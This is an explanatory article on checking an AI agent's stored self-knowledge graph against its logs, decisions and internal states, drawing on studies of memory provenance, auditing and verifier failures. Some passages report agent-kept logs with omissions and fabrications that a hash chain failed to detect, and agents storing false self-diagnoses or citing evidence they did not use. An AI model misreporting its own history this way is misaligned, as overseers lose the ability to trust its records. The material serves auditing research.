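# Can developers verify an AI system's self-model? Checking stored self-knowledge against the system's history, decisions and internal states

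## What a self-knowledge graph is and what checking one involves

A self-knowledge graph is a record that an AI agent keeps about itself. Its nodes stand for traits, beliefs, abilities and past events, and labelled links connect them. The graph is stored as ordinary data outside the agent's neural network, so developers can read it directly. For example, an agent might store the entry "I double-check dates because I once got a deadline wrong." This entry contains three claims: the agent got a deadline wrong, it now double-checks dates, and the mistake led to the habit. Reading the graph shows only that the agent has stored these claims. To find out whether they are true, developers have to examine logs of what the agent did, its later decisions, or the workings of the network.

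### Language models, agents and memory

These agents run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in and produce text. A neural network passes data through layers of small processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the layers come to detect features that no programmer wrote. So nobody can look up "careful with dates" in a network the way they could a line of code.

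As the network processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers between the input words and the output words, and compares them to neural activity in a brain, which is also hard to decode. Activations change with every word, while the network's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

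A model's context, or prompt, is the text it receives as input: the instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the surrounding software adds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls a model in its basic form stateless. It turns an input into an output and keeps nothing for the next one. A conversation on Tuesday doesn't change the weights, so the model can draw on it on Wednesday only if a program puts text about it back into the context.

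An agent is a model plus the programs that let it act over time. Foster's working definition has four parts: a goal $G$, a policy generator $\Pi$ that works out what to do while the agent is running, a memory $M$ that persists between interactions, and an interface $E$ to the environment. A bare language model does not meet this definition, partly because it lacks $M$. A self-knowledge graph is one component of $M$.

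An agent's memory soon becomes too large to fit in a prompt, or at least too expensive to process each time, so most agents use retrieval. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for the ATLAS physics experiment, explains the standard method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever selects relevant passages from a collection of documents, and a language model writes its answer with those passages in the context. The same two steps work when the collection is an agent's own memory, but a memory that the retriever doesn't select can't enter the prompt.

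A knowledge graph is one way to organise the collection. Nodes denote things and links denote relationships, so the smallest unit is a triplet of subject, relation and object. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026), which describes a memory system for agents, gives an example of why the links are useful. An agent learns that Alice manages the Berlin office, and later that the Berlin office handles European compliance. When asked about compliance, a program can follow the links back to Alice. A search for similar wording could easily miss her, since no stored sentence mentions both Alice and compliance.

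Graph memories also differ in how close their nodes are to the evidence. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, a survey by Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three kinds of node. Evidence nodes preserve pieces of the original interaction, fact nodes hold single assertions extracted from it, and abstraction nodes condense many observations into a general statement. A provenance link connects an assertion or an abstraction to the evidence it came from. The survey covers memories about users, where the evidence is what the user said and did. For an agent's memory about itself, the evidence is the log of the agent's own conduct. The deadline entry would be an abstraction node, ideally with a provenance link to the session in which the date went wrong.

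### Two places for a self-model

A self-model is whatever a system holds that represents its own traits, abilities, history or states. A graph is one form it can take. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), every agent starts with the text "I am a neutral individual", and the language model periodically rewrites that text from the latest twenty items in memory. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) specifies a versioned record with eleven components, including identity, goals, estimates of competence and an autobiographical history. Its rules allow updates only from evidence with known provenance and do not treat a self-description as trustworthy just because a language model generated it. Both designs keep the self-model in a store, a readable memory outside the weights, so a developer can print it out.

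The network may also hold a self-model, one that nobody can print out and read. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded a model's activations while the model answered questions as its usual assistant self and while it played a range of other roles, then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant at each layer. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other. It is debatable whether this direction represents the assistant's traits to the model or only marks how the model is currently writing, but it is a fair candidate for a self-model that no developer wrote down.

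Such a self-model also apparently shifts with the language the user writes in, whereas a stored text stays the same. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the assistant and other roles for several groups of languages, and compares each result with the English one by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.918 for languages with abundant training text, 0.860 for a middle group and 0.713 for languages with little. The contrast was also about half as strong in the last group as in the first. Editing the stored text would not in itself correct these differences.

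So an agent can have two self-models at once, and they can disagree. A graph might contain "I double-check dates" when the trained network has no tendency to do so. It is just as possible that the network habitually checks dates and the graph contains nothing about it.

### ID-RAG, a worked case

*ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, small enough to follow from end to end, that is meant to stop simulated characters from drifting. In a long simulation, a character's memory fills with recent events, and its defining traits get lost among them. The system therefore stores the character's identity in a separate graph and looks it up before every action.

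At time $t$ the graph is $C_t = (V_t, E_t)$. The nodes $V_t$ represent beliefs, traits, values, preferences or goals, and the links $E_t$ represent relations between them, such as cause, time order or the possession of an attribute. The agent then goes through a loop of eight steps:

1. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment.
2. A salience function $\sigma$ picks the most relevant items from the memory of events $M_t$, which gives $R_t = \sigma(M_t, o_t)$.
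3. The software composes the observation and these items into a working memory $WM_t$, a stretch of text for the prompt.
4. A function $\omega$ turns the working memory into a search query, $q_t = \omega(WM_t)$.
5. The query goes to the identity graph and brings back the relevant part, $K_t = \mathrm{retrieve}(C_t, q_t)$. This step can also take in the neighbours of each node it finds.
6. The software merges that part with the working memory: $WM'_t = WM_t \oplus K_t$.
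7. The language model $\Pi$ generates an action from the enlarged text, $A_t = \Pi(WM'_t)$.
8. Optionally, the system revises the graph in the light of what happened: $C_{t+1} = \mathrm{update}(C_t, o_t, M_t, A_t)$.

Steps 4 to 6 turn the graph into prompt text. In the version that Platnick and colleagues ran, a language model first reads a summary of the situation and returns a list of relation types in order of priority, with some keywords. For a conversation about pollution, it might list "values" and "believes" first and "has_experience_in" after them. The program collects triplets with those relations and uses the keywords only if it finds none. A template then turns each triplet into a sentence, so (Alice, is_politically, Conservative) becomes "Alice is politically Conservative." These sentences go into the working memory under the heading "Identity characteristics", and the model generates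 its action from the full prompt, which includes them.

By the time the model acts, then, the graph has been reduced to some sentences about Alice. The graphs in the experiment were also very simple. Alice's had 17 nodes and 16 links, and Bob's had 16 nodes and 15 links. Those numbers fit a star, with the character in the middle and one link to each fact, and every sentence in the plain-text version is about the character. A list would have held the same information. The deadline entry needs more than a star, since its "because" links two facts, neither of which is the agent.

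### The election simulation

Platnick and colleagues ran the test as a mayoral election in Riverbend, a fictional town, using Concordia, Google DeepMind's framework for social simulations. Alice, a conservative urban planner, ran against Bob, a progressive one. A third agent spread disinformation about Alice, and two more were voters. Each simulation had seven steps, each representing one hour. They tested agents based on three language models, one at a time: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

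For each model, the researchers compared three versions of the candidates. In the baseline version, the language model wrote a new self-description from the candidate's memories at every step, without using a graph. The second version always had the complete graph in its prompt. The third used ID-RAG and saw only the parts of the graph that were retrieved. Each version ran four times, for a total of twelve simulations per model.

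To measure identity recall, the researchers asked the candidates twenty questions at every step about their profession, values, career and so on, and scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the correct one. Baseline scores centred on 0.56 for GPT-4o, 0.53 for GPT-4o mini and 0.51 for Qwen, and fell during the day with the two GPT models. By the fourth step, ID-RAG scored higher than the baseline with all three models. The gain was clearest with GPT-4o mini, where Alice scored 0.58 at the last step, compared with a baseline of 0.51, and Bob scored 0.60, compared with 0.52.

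The right answers came from the graph, which candidates with ID-RAG could query during the quiz and baseline candidates could not. The gain therefore shows that retrieval delivers the stored text and that the model uses it in its answers. That is useful to know about the engineering, but it falls far short of showing self-knowledge.

For a second measure, GPT-4.1 read the whole graph and graded each action from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted the character. Alice's actions fitted better under ID-RAG with both GPT models. Bob's results were more mixed, partly because his taste for rapid modernisation fitted poorly with an election about the environment. Qwen's candidates scored around 9 in every version, including the baseline, because they got stuck in repetitive conversations and did little that could contradict their characters.

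The third result is how long a simulation took to complete its seven steps, which the researchers call time to convergence. ID-RAG cut this time by 19% with GPT-4o and by 58% with GPT-4o mini, where it fell from about 524 minutes to 218. Platnick and colleagues attribute the reduction to fewer circular conversations. Putting the whole graph in the prompt cut the time by 41% with GPT-4o, but only to 409 minutes with GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that a long description is too much for the weaker model to handle. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because each version had only four runs and the totals include the response time of a commercial service.

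### Handwritten graphs and grown ones

Platnick and colleagues wrote both graphs by hand. They did not implement step 8, so neither graph changed during a simulation, and what happened to Alice on election day could not alter the record of who she was.

The candidates' pasts also came from the graphs. Before the simulations began, GPT-4.1 used the text of each graph and some shared background about the town to write a matching set of timestamped formative memories. According to Alice's graph, she began her career working in heritage districts, and her memories could hardly contradict this because they were written from the graph. This reverses the order in an agent that learns about itself, where events come first and the self-description follows. The model also added details that weren't in the graphs. In one self-description that the baseline Bob generated, he prefers the logic of machines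 to human unpredictability "from a young age", but his graph contains nothing about his childhood.

The election therefore cannot show whether a self-knowledge graph reflects experience. The candidates' only experience was seven simulated hours, which the graphs did not reflect. If the researchers had written that Alice began her career in a submarine yard, repeating it would have counted as correct on the quiz. Coherent behaviour is evidence that an agent follows its graph, but an agent can follow a false graph as steadily as a true one. This is not a fault in the experiment, whose aim was coherence. The researchers list updates from evidence, with provenance tracking, as future work.

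Some members of the team have since tried to derive such graphs from data. In *Situation Graph Prediction for User Perspective Modeling*, Shin, Alirezaie and colleagues (2026) had three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) reconstruct graphs from emails, chat logs, images and other traces. The graphs described 75 situations in the life of one fictional marketing analyst, so the task was to model a user rather than the agent itself. The researchers generated each graph before its traces, which gave them a correct answer to compare with. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and near-synonyms get credit, the best model scored 0.62 with three worked examples and 0.29 with none. All three recovered surface facts, such as places and participants, better than inner states such as emotions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do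 better overall, but one would expect the same order of difficulty for self-descriptions. For example, it is a surface fact that an agent misstated a date, but an inference about its inner state that it is careful as a result.

In other systems, the graph grows. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for about twelve weeks on the open internet, with messaging accounts and a fixed monthly budget. Each agent builds a memory graph from its own activity and has two short text files, SOUL and IDENTITY, about who it takes itself to be. Software inserts these files into the prompt every time the agent wakes, and the agent can rewrite them. After about ten weeks, the main part of one agent's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. This agent had been waking every five minutes, which used most of its daily budget, and according to the logs it realised that each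 time it woke, a self without memories had to reconstruct itself from a diary. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote its SOUL file around a greeting: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here."

A developer can check whether this graph matches the system's history, because session logs record that history. Masumori and colleagues inspected the graph's clusters, which looked coherent, and tested how well it served retrieval, using twelve queries and a language model as judge. The graph scored highest of four methods on relevance. They did not test whether it matched the history. A language model sets the strength of each link by judging how closely two statements are related in meaning, so a link marked as causal records a judgement that one thing caused another. The "because" in the deadline entry would rest on such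 a judgement, which would be its weakest point.

The omission is typical of the field. Nguyen and colleagues found that the common tests of long-term memory mostly check whether the agent's final answer is right and rarely check whether the graph behind it is correct.

### Three meanings of "actual experience"

Developers who ask whether a graph reflects an agent's actual experience may have any of three things in mind.

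One is the recorded history, meaning the logs of what the agent saw, said and did. The deadline entry reflects experience in this sense if a log shows the agent giving a wrong deadline. Logs are incomplete, and someone chose what to record, but two people can read the same log and agree on what it contains.

Experience can also mean the model's internal state, which is the pattern of activations in its network while it processes something. An entry such as "I was unsure about the date" is about this state. Conversation logs do not contain activations, but developers who still have the same weights and text can run the model again and record them. Interpreting the activations is harder. Anthropic has trained a system that translates activations into English, but warns that the translations can be wrong and sometimes include invented details that were not in the text.

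The last meaning is felt experience, meaning what it is like, if it is like anything, to be the system. A reader may take "getting that deadline wrong bothered me" as a claim about felt experience.

The checks available to developers differ in which of these they can reach.

| Check | What it can bear on |
|---|---|
| Comparing an entry with the logs, by way of its provenance link | Recorded history |
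| Reading the write log, the record of every change to the store | Recorded history, for the part that concerns the store itself |
| Changing an entry and watching the agent's decisions | Whether decisions depend on the entry, which is a different matter from whether it is true |
| Reading or altering activations | Internal state |
| Asking the system about itself | Nothing by itself; recorded history or internal state once developers compare the answer with logs or activations |

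Nothing in the right-hand column of the table concerns felt experience. Every check compares texts, logs, numbers or behaviour with one another, and inferring felt experience from any of these would require an accepted theory of which physical or computational processes are accompanied by it, which doesn't exist. If every check on the deadline entry succeeded, a developer could be confident that the agent got a deadline wrong, that the entry came from that error, and that it now changes how the agent handles dates, but these results would not help settle whether the agent ever felt bothered by the error.

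### From history to report

Between an event in an agent's past and something the agent later says about itself lies a chain:

history → entry → consolidation → retrieval → decision → report

Each link can fail while the others hold, and the deadline entry can illustrate all of the failures.

An entry may be wrong from the moment the system writes it. For example, the system might record "I once got a deadline wrong" when the log shows that a user supplied the wrong date and the agent merely repeated it. Relevant evidence can also be left out of later revisions. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, the language model rewrites a self-description from the latest twenty memories, so its input no longer includes errors from further back. Some designs guard against this with explicit links to the evidence. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) describes a persona that the system revises from records of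 events, with a version history and a link from each revision to its evidence. Its demonstration used all 141 episodes of the television series *Young Sheldon*, so the history was a fictional character's.

The next step is consolidation, which merges, strengthens or weakens entries as evidence accumulates. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes how an agent that has observed several similar events can merge them into one general node. One wrong deadline and two time zone mix-ups could become "I am bad with dates", which is broader than anything in the logs. The ElephantBroker system of Lupascu and Lupascu runs a process in idle periods that reinforces useful facts and lets unused ones decay. It also tracks how well the evidence supports each fact, which is necessary because an entry can be useful without being accurate. For example, a false memory of a missed deadline might make an agent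 more careful. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an error in the source material can persist in the abstractions built from it, and provenance links make correction possible but don't guarantee it.

An accurate entry can affect the agent's decision only if it reaches the prompt. In ID-RAG, that depends on which relation types the query-builder selects. If the deadline entry is stored under "has_experience_in" and the query covers only "values" and "believes", the agent books a flight without it, even though anyone inspecting the graph would find nothing wrong.

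Even when the entry is in the prompt, the model may not act on it, and language models sometimes fail to use stored summaries they have been given. Or the agent may check the date out of a habit it learned in training, in which case its behaviour matches the entry but deleting the entry would change nothing. Reading the graph and observing the agent can't distinguish this case from one in which the entry caused the check. To do that, developers have to remove or alter the entry, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the agent stops checking the date.

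The last link in the chain is the agent's own account. When asked why it checked the date, the agent answers that it once got a deadline wrong. This may be the correct explanation, or the agent may have checked the date for some other reason and be repeating the stored entry. If the entry is false, the answer will match the store but be wrong about the past. A report can also leave out what the store contains. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, installed sixteen synthetic identities in agents built on three versions of GPT-5.6, for 48 combinations. Each identity included a "direct parent", the identity that came just before it in its lineage. The agents gave the parent's correct name in all 48 answers when asked for it directly, but in only one when asked to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from.

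Part of that gap comes from the wording, since "where you come from" does not obviously include a parent's name. In a follow-up with eight identities, Zhao and Zhao kept the four sentences but named the fields they wanted, and the number of answers containing all three identifiers they were looking for rose from none to seven. The information had been in the store throughout. These identities, like Alice's and Bob's, were written in advance and have no history behind them, so the benchmark measures how faithfully the answers match a declared identity. A developer who uses an agent's self-description as evidence cannot conclude that the store has lost an item because an open answer omits it, or that the item has any effect when nobody asks about it because the agent reports it correctly in reply to a direct question.

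## Whether a stored entry follows from the recorded history

When an agent writes its own entries, which the agents that Zhao and Zhao tested did not, developers can ask whether each entry follows from the agent's history. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) compares the recorded interactions to premises and the new entry to a conclusion drawn from them. Liu and Zhao say a memory has semantic derivation integrity if the history available when the system wrote it supports every claim in it.

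Whether the log supports an entry depends partly on when the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent writes "I double-check dates because I once got a deadline wrong" in the same session as the mistake. It has had no chance to form a habit, so the log can support at most an intention to check dates in future. The entry will become true if the agent goes on to check them, but it was a guess when the agent wrote it.

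### Splitting an entry into obligations

Liu and Zhao call their auditing method DerivAudit. It starts by splitting an entry into semantic obligations, which are the claims, relations and qualifications that must all hold for the entry to be right. Their example is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." The history has to show the move and the job, that both really happened, and that the job was the reason for the move. The deadline entry splits in a similar way:

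| Obligation | What the history would have to show | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Past error: the agent got a deadline wrong | The agent gave one date when the evidence available to it pointed to another | The agent repeated a wrong date that a user had supplied |
| Habit: the agent double-checks dates | Repeated checks before the agent wrote the entry | A promise to check dates from now on |
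| Causal link: the error led to the habit | The checks would not have happened without the error | The checks began after the error |

A labeller, usually a language model, then decides whether each obligation is clear enough to be true or false, whether any of the passages from the history establish it, and whether any establish its opposite. It makes the first decision from the entry alone, before it sees any evidence. A clear obligation is labelled "supported" if there is evidence only for it and "contradicted" if there is evidence only against it. If there is no evidence either way, the label is "insufficient evidence", because missing evidence in a log doesn't count against an entry. Unclear obligations and those with conflicting evidence are labelled "ambiguous". Liu and Zhao have a program work out the label from these decisions because labels that models chose directly were less stable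 when the wording of the instructions changed.

One failed obligation is enough to fail the whole entry. If $O(m)$ is the set of obligations in a memory $m$, $E$ is the evidence and $\ell(o, E)$ is the label of obligation $o$, the rule is

$$Y(m, E) = \mathbf{1}[\forall o \in O(m):\ \ell(o, E) = \text{SUPPORTED}],$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a supported memory and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, the deadline entry would often fail because it claims that the error caused the habit. A log can show an error in March and regular checks from April, but the checks might have started because the developers switched to a newer model in between. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents' actions can be traced, points out that a claim of causal dependence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Unless the software itself triggers a step in response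 to an event, developers generally have to test such a claim by removing the supposed cause and running the agent again. With only the log to go on, the honest course is to store the error and the habit as separate entries, without the causal link.

### Looking beyond the cited passages

A provenance link normally leads only to the few passages the writing model cited. If those passages don't support the entry, the entry may be wrong, or the model may have cited too little. DerivAudit distinguishes the two by judging each entry twice. In the citation-only view, the labeller gets just the cited passages. In the expanded-history view, it also gets up to twelve passages that a keyword search finds in the earlier history, for a total of at most sixteen. The passages appear in chronological order, with no marks to show which ones the model cited. DerivAudit excludes conversations that took place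 after the entry was written, and it doesn't count older memories as independent evidence for claims that come from the same history.

Liu and Zhao checked 400 unedited memories against both the passages they cited and the wider history. Half came from each of two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem-Medium ones. In both collections, the wider history supplied the missing support for about 60% of these. A developer who deleted every memory that its cited passages didn't fully support would therefore delete more memories that the wider history supports than ones it doesn't. Even with the wider history, 17% to 21% of all the memories remained unsupported.

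More context can also count against an entry. According to one memory, Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. He had said that he was learning the violin, but the four months came from his answer to a question about the piano. The labellers judged this memory supported when they saw only the cited passages, and unsupported when they saw the wider history. According to another memory, a woman was actively building a sports academy, but she had only said that she hoped to establish one. An agent makes the same mistake about itself when it promises to double-check dates and immediately records "I double-check dates".

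The percentages are less certain than they look. A keyword search can miss relevant passages that use different words, so an entry that remains unsupported may have support elsewhere in the log. Liu and Zhao allow for this by treating a case as unresolved if the search reached its limit. The labels are also uncertain because they came mainly from two instances of a language model, with a third settling disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample, but few of the memories contained an explicit relation such as "because", where judgements are probably hardest. The memories printed in the paper are also about people in the conversations, so the rates are only a rough guide to how well agents describe themselves.

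Evaluators can depend less on models' labels by using a history whose correct derivation is already known. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, records a graph for each question. The correct answer is at the root, the events that support it are the leaves, and each intermediate step has a known correct value. An evaluator can then see where a system went wrong as well as whether its answer was right. This works for a benchmark, but an agent's real logs don't come with such a graph.

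### Checking entries before they are stored

A system can also run the check before it stores an entry. A language model acting as verifier reads the proposed entry and the evidence and produces a support score $s$. The system stores the entry if $s$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Raising the threshold keeps out more unsupported entries, but also more good ones.

Liu and Zhao evaluated three open models as verifiers on the 391 memories that had resolved labels, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. Each verifier was tested in three settings: with only the cited passages, with the wider history, and with the wider history plus a list of the entry's obligations.

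| Verifier | Unsupported memories admitted, citations only | Same, wider history | Same, wider history and obligations | Supported memories admitted, wider history and obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Even in the most thorough setting, the verifiers admitted 59% to 89% of the unsupported memories. These rates imply that the most thorough check would reduce the unsupported share of stored memories from 20% with no check to about 14% using Gemma, 17% using Qwen and 18% using Llama. Passing a check of this kind is therefore very weak evidence that an entry is true.

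Gemma correctly admitted 58.0% of the memories whose support lay outside their citations when it was given only the citations, and 95.5% when it was given more of the history. But the extra passages also led Gemma and Llama to admit more unsupported memories. These models are fairly small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may be better verifiers.

### How more evidence and more checks can backfire

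To find out why the verifiers accepted so many invalid memories, Liu and Zhao built 70 families of matched examples. Each family pairs a valid memory with an invalid one, and presents the evidence for each either in one place or spread over several passages. When the evidence for an invalid memory is spread out, the history contains plausible premises but nothing that supports the relation between them. Qwen caught only 8.6% of these memories when it judged each one as a whole, and 11.4% when it had a list of obligations.

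Valid memories often need evidence from several conversations, so a verifier has to combine passages. But having several plausible passages also makes a false combination harder to reject. This problem has been called the distributed-evidence paradox. For the deadline entry, one session might contain the error and another a careful check of a date. Both passages are genuine and on topic, so a verifier that finds them may accept the entry's causal claim, which neither passage supports.

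A control experiment by Liu and Zhao counts against the explanation that models simply lose track of distant passages in long contexts. They kept the invalid memories but replaced the plausible premises with irrelevant passages of the same length in the same positions. Qwen's acceptance rate fell from 65–88%, depending on the format of the check, to 0–10%. So the model detected when the premises were missing, but when they were present, it failed to detect that the conclusion did not follow from them.

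Checking each claim separately makes unsupported relations between claims harder to detect, because the relation isn't part of either claim. In a set of 512 controlled records, claim-by-claim checking caught 16.5% of the unsupported relations with Qwen and none with Gemma or Llama. Adding the relations to the checklist raised Gemma's detection rate to 98.7%, but Gemma then accepted only 76.9% of the valid memories that needed several passages. Qwen caught 29.1% with the same method, less than half of what it caught when judging each memory as a whole.

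Verifiers can reject more valid memories when they have more statements to check. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and, without changing them, added true statements to the list the verifiers had to confirm. With four extra statements, acceptance fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama. Qwen's acceptance hardly changed, although its support score fell for nearly every memory. Some loss is inevitable when every statement has to pass. If a verifier had a 5% chance of wrongly doubting each true statement, independently of the others, it would reject 14% of valid entries with three statements and 30% of those with seven. Gemma's drop is far steeper than that. A detailed and accurate account of an agent's past could therefore be less likely to be stored than a vague one.

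Some systems use fixed rules instead of a verifier's judgement. In *LEDGER* (2026), the language model only proposes claims, and the rules determine which are stored. One rule rejects a claim if its value does not appear in the event it came from. This would catch an invented deadline, but the violin memory might well pass, since "violin" and "four months" both occur in the conversation. *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026), which also uses rules to check entries against their sources, acknowledges that such rules may reject an accurate paraphrase and that shared words don't guarantee the right meaning.

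Rules are more useful for facts that a program can read straight from the log. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined agents that write down why they failed and read their notes before the next attempt. Some stored a confident but false diagnosis and kept acting on it, despite evidence against it in the task. When the agent's open-ended diagnosis was replaced with failure signals that a program extracted from the record of the attempt, the rate at which the notes mentioned the correct object rose from 0% to 86%. For the deadline entry, a program could similarly compare the date the agent gave with the date in the source document, but it could not extract the reason that follows "because" in this way.

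### What provenance has to record

All of these checks require the history to be available and the system to have recorded how it used it. Wang and colleagues list what should accompany every write to memory:

- the type of source and the time of writing
- which agent wrote the entry
- the supporting evidence
- the operation that turned the evidence into the entry, such as summarising or inferring
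- a level of confidence and the history of later updates

An auditor can use the time an entry was written to exclude evidence that did not exist yet. The operation that produced the entry indicates what kind of error to look for, since copying a sentence and inferring a habit lead to different kinds of error.

The source of a provenance link also matters. Wang and colleagues call a link instrumented if the software recorded it as it ran, inferred if a person or model added it afterwards, and declared if the agent reported it. For instance, the software can record that the agent had session 12 in its context when it wrote the deadline entry. But whether session 12 supports the entry is always a judgement, and a citation by the agent is the weakest form of it. An entry can come from a session that doesn't support it, as the violin memory did, so even a complete set of provenance links doesn't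 show that the entries are supported.

Links between entries are necessary too, because agents often write new entries on the basis of old ones. Suppose an agent makes one mistake, records "I am bad with dates", and repeats the statement in five weekly summaries. A developer may find six entries that agree and take this as strong evidence, although all of them come from the same mistake. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for counting the sources. A record with no parents is its own root, and any other record has the roots of all its parents:

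$$\mathrm{Roots}(r) = \bigcup_{j \in \mathrm{parents}(r)} \mathrm{Roots}(r_j).$$

The six entries then share a single root. Counting roots is reliable only if the links are intact, because a summary that has lost the link to its parent looks like a new source. Two separate roots may also share a cause, such as a calendar that gave the wrong date both times.

Developers can't usually restore this information later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, defines an entry as its content plus seven other fields, including its provenance and a link to the decisions it influenced. Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. When such a system condenses several episodes into a summary, the sources tend to disappear, so an auditor can't trace the summary back to them. Ding and colleagues therefore require a system that compresses an entry to keep enough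 of its provenance for someone to verify and correct the result. Of the 435 works they classified, 200 deal with writing to memory, but only 87 with validating what was written and 88 with auditing its use.

People outside the developer's organisation also have trouble getting the records. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the same team examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. With only the code, an outsider could learn how such a system writes entries about itself, but could not check a particular entry against what happened.

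### When the log is incomplete

Logs leave things out, so they are an imperfect standard for checking stored entries. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log records both steps but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the second version. If the agent then stored "I follow the email policy", the log would seem to support the entry, but the unlogged attempt might contradict it. The paper reports that current traces rarely represent retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate steps.

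A log protected from tampering can still be incomplete or false. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each item contains a code computed from the one before, so any later change breaks the sequence. But an event that was never logged leaves no break. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log kept by the agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28. This is a good reason to compare a self-knowledge graph with records that the agent's software doesn't control, such as those of the mail server or the calendar.

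Fuller logs would also help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to record inputs, tool use, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that include rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. That influence is the hardest of these to record, because the model writes its own reasoning trace and, as Wang and colleagues note, may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

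Omissions matter most for entries about habits. A single log item can establish that the agent once got a deadline wrong, but a developer can't establish that it double-checks dates without knowing about the times it didn't. Those are easy to miss in a log that records only what the agent did.

### Accurate entries that teach the wrong lesson

An entry can match a complete log and still be a poor lesson. Suppose the agent took the deadline from an official calendar that is right 99 times out of 100, but was wrong this time. The error happened and the agent now checks every date, so the entry may be entirely true. But trusting the calendar was reasonable, and one error is little reason to start checking every date.

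*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether this kind of chance affects later decisions through the lessons that models write for themselves. The study used 256 simulated tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In the central condition, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which failed because of a temporary error. A language model read the record of this run and wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It saw the full success record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one memory item, either the lesson or a comparison item.

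The experiment covered 11 models and produced 90,084 valid answers. The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when memory held the lesson from the failed run, and 0.4% of the time when it held either an irrelevant item or a lesson from a successful run. The lesson from the failed run added no new observations, since the prompt already contained both the success record and the failure.

Part of this effect may be reasonable caution. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and about 18 points in the other half. Without that statement, a recent failure might mean the tool was still broken, so switching was not clearly a mistake. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the lesson's advice. No memory item simply repeated that the tool had failed, so the second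 mention of the failure could account for some of the effect.

Lucky successes did much less harm than unlucky failures. When the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to succeed, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for models given an irrelevant item. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions for writing lessons may explain why failures did more harm. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to reflect on why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something needs to change.

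After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases with its own lesson in memory, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Qwen wrote in one of its lessons that if the first backup tool failed, it should try the other immediately, within the same run. That advice is sensible within a run, but in the next session Qwen applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool.

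DerivAudit would probably not catch Qwen's lesson, because it checks assertions against the history, and "try the other tool" is a recommendation, which the log can't support or contradict. Judging a lesson requires comparing the agent's decision with what it knew at the time. Nakayashiki tried adding this comparison to the writing instructions. A three-sentence note asked the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known before the outcome, and this reduced the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither helped much with Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%. All the failures in the experiment were temporary, so these instructions might also discourage a model from learning that a tool really had broken.

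Checking the deadline entry against the history requires more than the session in which the agent got the date wrong. One error in two hundred dates should teach a different lesson than one error in three, but the entry is the same in both cases. A developer could tell them apart only if the system had also recorded how many dates the agent handled correctly.

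## Whether the memory's update mechanisms ran

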